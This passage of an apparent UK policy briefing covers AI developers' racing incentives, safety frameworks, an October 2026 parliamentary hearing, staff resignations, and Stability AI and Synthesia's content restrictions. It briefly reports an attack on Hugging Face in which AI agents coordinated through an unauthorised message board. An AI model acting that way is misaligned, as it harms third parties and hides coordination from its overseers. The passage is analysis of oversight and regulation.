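Whether a careful company reduces risk by competing depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a careless company leads and 5% if a careful one does. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 10% to 7.5%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and this raises both risks by half, to 15% and 7.5%, the overall risk is 11.25%. In this example, the careful company does more harm than good if its entry raises both risks by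 more than a third.

There is some evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. However, when Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in 2026, it gave its competitors' progress as a reason, so competition can also lead developers to relax their safety commitments.

The evaluator METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, White told the Business Committee. METR thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though it was very uncertain. Anthropic broadly agreed. Whatever Anthropic's intentions, its rivals have to match that pace or fall behind.

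In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. This would remove the race, but OpenAI decides whether another project is careful enough and close enough, and investors in 2026 seem unlikely to agree that Anthropic qualifies.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to "pace the frontier". He set out principles for legislation at the start of December, and White said that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards them. In the example's terms, Amodei is asking for a move from £40 million each to £100 million each.

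Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after that call. This isn't hypocrisy if he meant that companies should slow down together. But Anthropic gave up nothing at the time by making the call, so such appeals deserve less weight than support for a specific bill or a delay that loses sales. If Anthropic has since paused its next model, as Reed's question suggests, that would be much better evidence of its sincerity.

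The company's refusal to give MPs the full METR report shows how competition can also block oversight. White argued that the missing passages could help other developers move faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work hard to verify. The risk of helping competitors is a reasonable objection to publishing the passages, but a weak objection to showing them to MPs in confidence. Byrne replied that the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

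A government can stop developers from withholding safety evidence more easily than it can slow the race between them. AISI already keeps developers' secrets, and a law could require developers to give an independent body all the evidence for their safety claims but let them redact the public version. A developer would then have no competitive reason to hide the evidence, provided its rivals had to supply the same.

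### What MPs heard on 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to appear in person. The letters it published on 22 September suggested three lines of questioning (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The first was whether the law should require safety testing before release or let companies decide whether a model needs it. The second was whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception and signs that human control was failing. The third was what would stop competition from causing a "race to the bottom in safety".

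MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first heard from people who had worked on these problems. The witnesses in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; the researcher Aengus Lynch; and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

In *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Koopman (2026) reports that Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He said he resigned from OpenAI because he came to believe it would not behave responsibly as it pursued superintelligence. He also said that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, described resistance there to calling its technology dangerous,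 but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since.

This is first-hand evidence about how OpenAI treated its staff, though both men had left by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, on which many AI researchers disagree with Kokotajlo.

The four companies then shared a panel scheduled for an hour, or about 15 minutes each. Lord Booth-Smith appeared for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. At least three of the four worked in policy. If MPs want to know why a company judged a particular model safe to release, they should also call the person who made the decision.

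The next day, Liam Byrne said there was "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed for safety, the Business Committee reported. He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Ministers tabled their AI clause for the Cyber Bill six days after the hearing.

Byrne gave a politician's summary, but the companies' written commitments, which predate the hearing, do differ on all three of the committee's subjects, as the table shows. The last column refers to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which includes outside evaluation of the riskiest models and reporting of serious incidents.

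| Developer | When it would hold back | If a rival is less careful | EU code on testing and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | If it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | The promise to delay no longer applies once it isn't leading | Signed |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | At "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards | May relax its safeguards after a public announcement | Signed |
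| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Until an internal committee accepts the safety case | May not adopt all of its own measures | Signed |
| Meta (February 2025) | If the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that it can't prevent | Its model may no longer count as unique | Refused |

Three of the companies have accepted outside evaluation and incident reporting in Europe, where the AI Act required something similar anyway. That doesn't commit them to a British duty, but it makes it harder for them to argue that one would be unworkable. All four already have to report incidents to California. Their positions on racing are more alike. Each has left itself an exception that lets it do less on safety if others do less, and a common rule would make that exception unnecessary.

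### Promises in Seoul and Washington

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to explain what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

By March 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including the four biggest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight of the signatories missed the deadline. Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise. Whether each of the four has kept the hardest part, staying within its limits, is a matter of opinion, because a company sets its own limit and can raise it when a model approaches it without technically breaking the promise.

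Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to the most prominent British complaint. Google published the model's safety information weeks after people could use the model. When 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, it replied that it was fulfilling them and that its testers had included AISI. The dispute was partly about timing. The commitments require openness about safety work but don't require companies to publish the information on the day of release. A statutory duty could specify when they must publish it.

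It is too early to judge the voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The accord covers more of the leading American developers than a British agreement could, which should reduce their fear of losing to an American rival, but it does not cover Chinese developers.

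### Staff who leave

Employees can see whether a company follows its framework, and some have resigned over what they saw. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a warning that a group of current and former staff issued in June 2024. The group wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and outside experts. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

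David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is harder for OpenAI to dismiss as old news. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI calls the method "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, watching for problems and improving its safeguards.

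There is a good argument for that method, since millions of users find faults that a test team would miss. Robinson objects that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as the models do. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) says that he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Dame Chi Onwurah's letter in the House of Commons publication, the agents in that attack had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Learning from mistakes is a sensible way to fix a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but a poor way to find out whether an agent can get into a hospital's systems.

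OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Robinson thinks the main problem is the company's culture and wants it to take as much care as nuclear operators do. But regulation helped create the nuclear industry's culture. In Britain, operators need a licence, and inspectors can stop them from operating. If Robinson is right, a law that only requires more documents will probably disappoint its supporters.

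Anthropic has lost staff over safety as well. Koopman (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that MPs invited the researcher, Jacob Coxon, to give evidence, though Coxon was not on the witness list for 13 October. People who resign in public are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Those who stay usually own shares in the company, which may discourage them from speaking up. The most useful testimony for MPs is about things they can check, such as whether a test was shortened or a report was changed before publication.

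### Two British startups that restrict their own products

Smaller British developers face the same trade-off, though their products pose different dangers. Stability AI, which appeared on the first panel of the Lords inquiry in *Large language models* (Communications and Digital Committee, 2023), makes image models that people have misused to create sexual images of real women and of children. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 known images of child abuse in a public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

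Stability AI had already tried a technical restriction in November 2022, when it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures. The company loosened the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later. The restriction also gave limited protection, since Stability AI couldn't recall older versions and people could keep using them. The company's licence forbids illegal uses, which deters identifiable businesses but not anonymous abusers.

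Synthesia, a London company, makes videos in which a realistic AI presenter reads a script. In 2023 the research firm Graphika found that a pro-Chinese propaganda campaign had used Synthesia's presenters to read fake news. The company requires a person's consent before copying their face, checks scripts before making the videos, and limits news-style content to approved business customers.

Those rules cost the company some sales and staff time, but probably not a ruinous amount. If customers submit 100,000 scripts a month, software flags 2% of them, and a moderator spends five minutes on each flagged script, the reviews take 167 hours a month, or about one full-time job. Because this cost grows with the number of customers, it burdens a young company much less than a fixed cost would.

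Synthesia can enforce its rules because its model runs only on its own computers. Caution also helps its sales, because its main customers are large companies making training videos, and they don't want to share a supplier with propagandists. Stability AI's restrictions drove some users back to its older models. For a startup whose models people can run themselves, a law against making sexual images of real people without consent does more to prevent harm than any filter, because it applies to users whichever model they choose.
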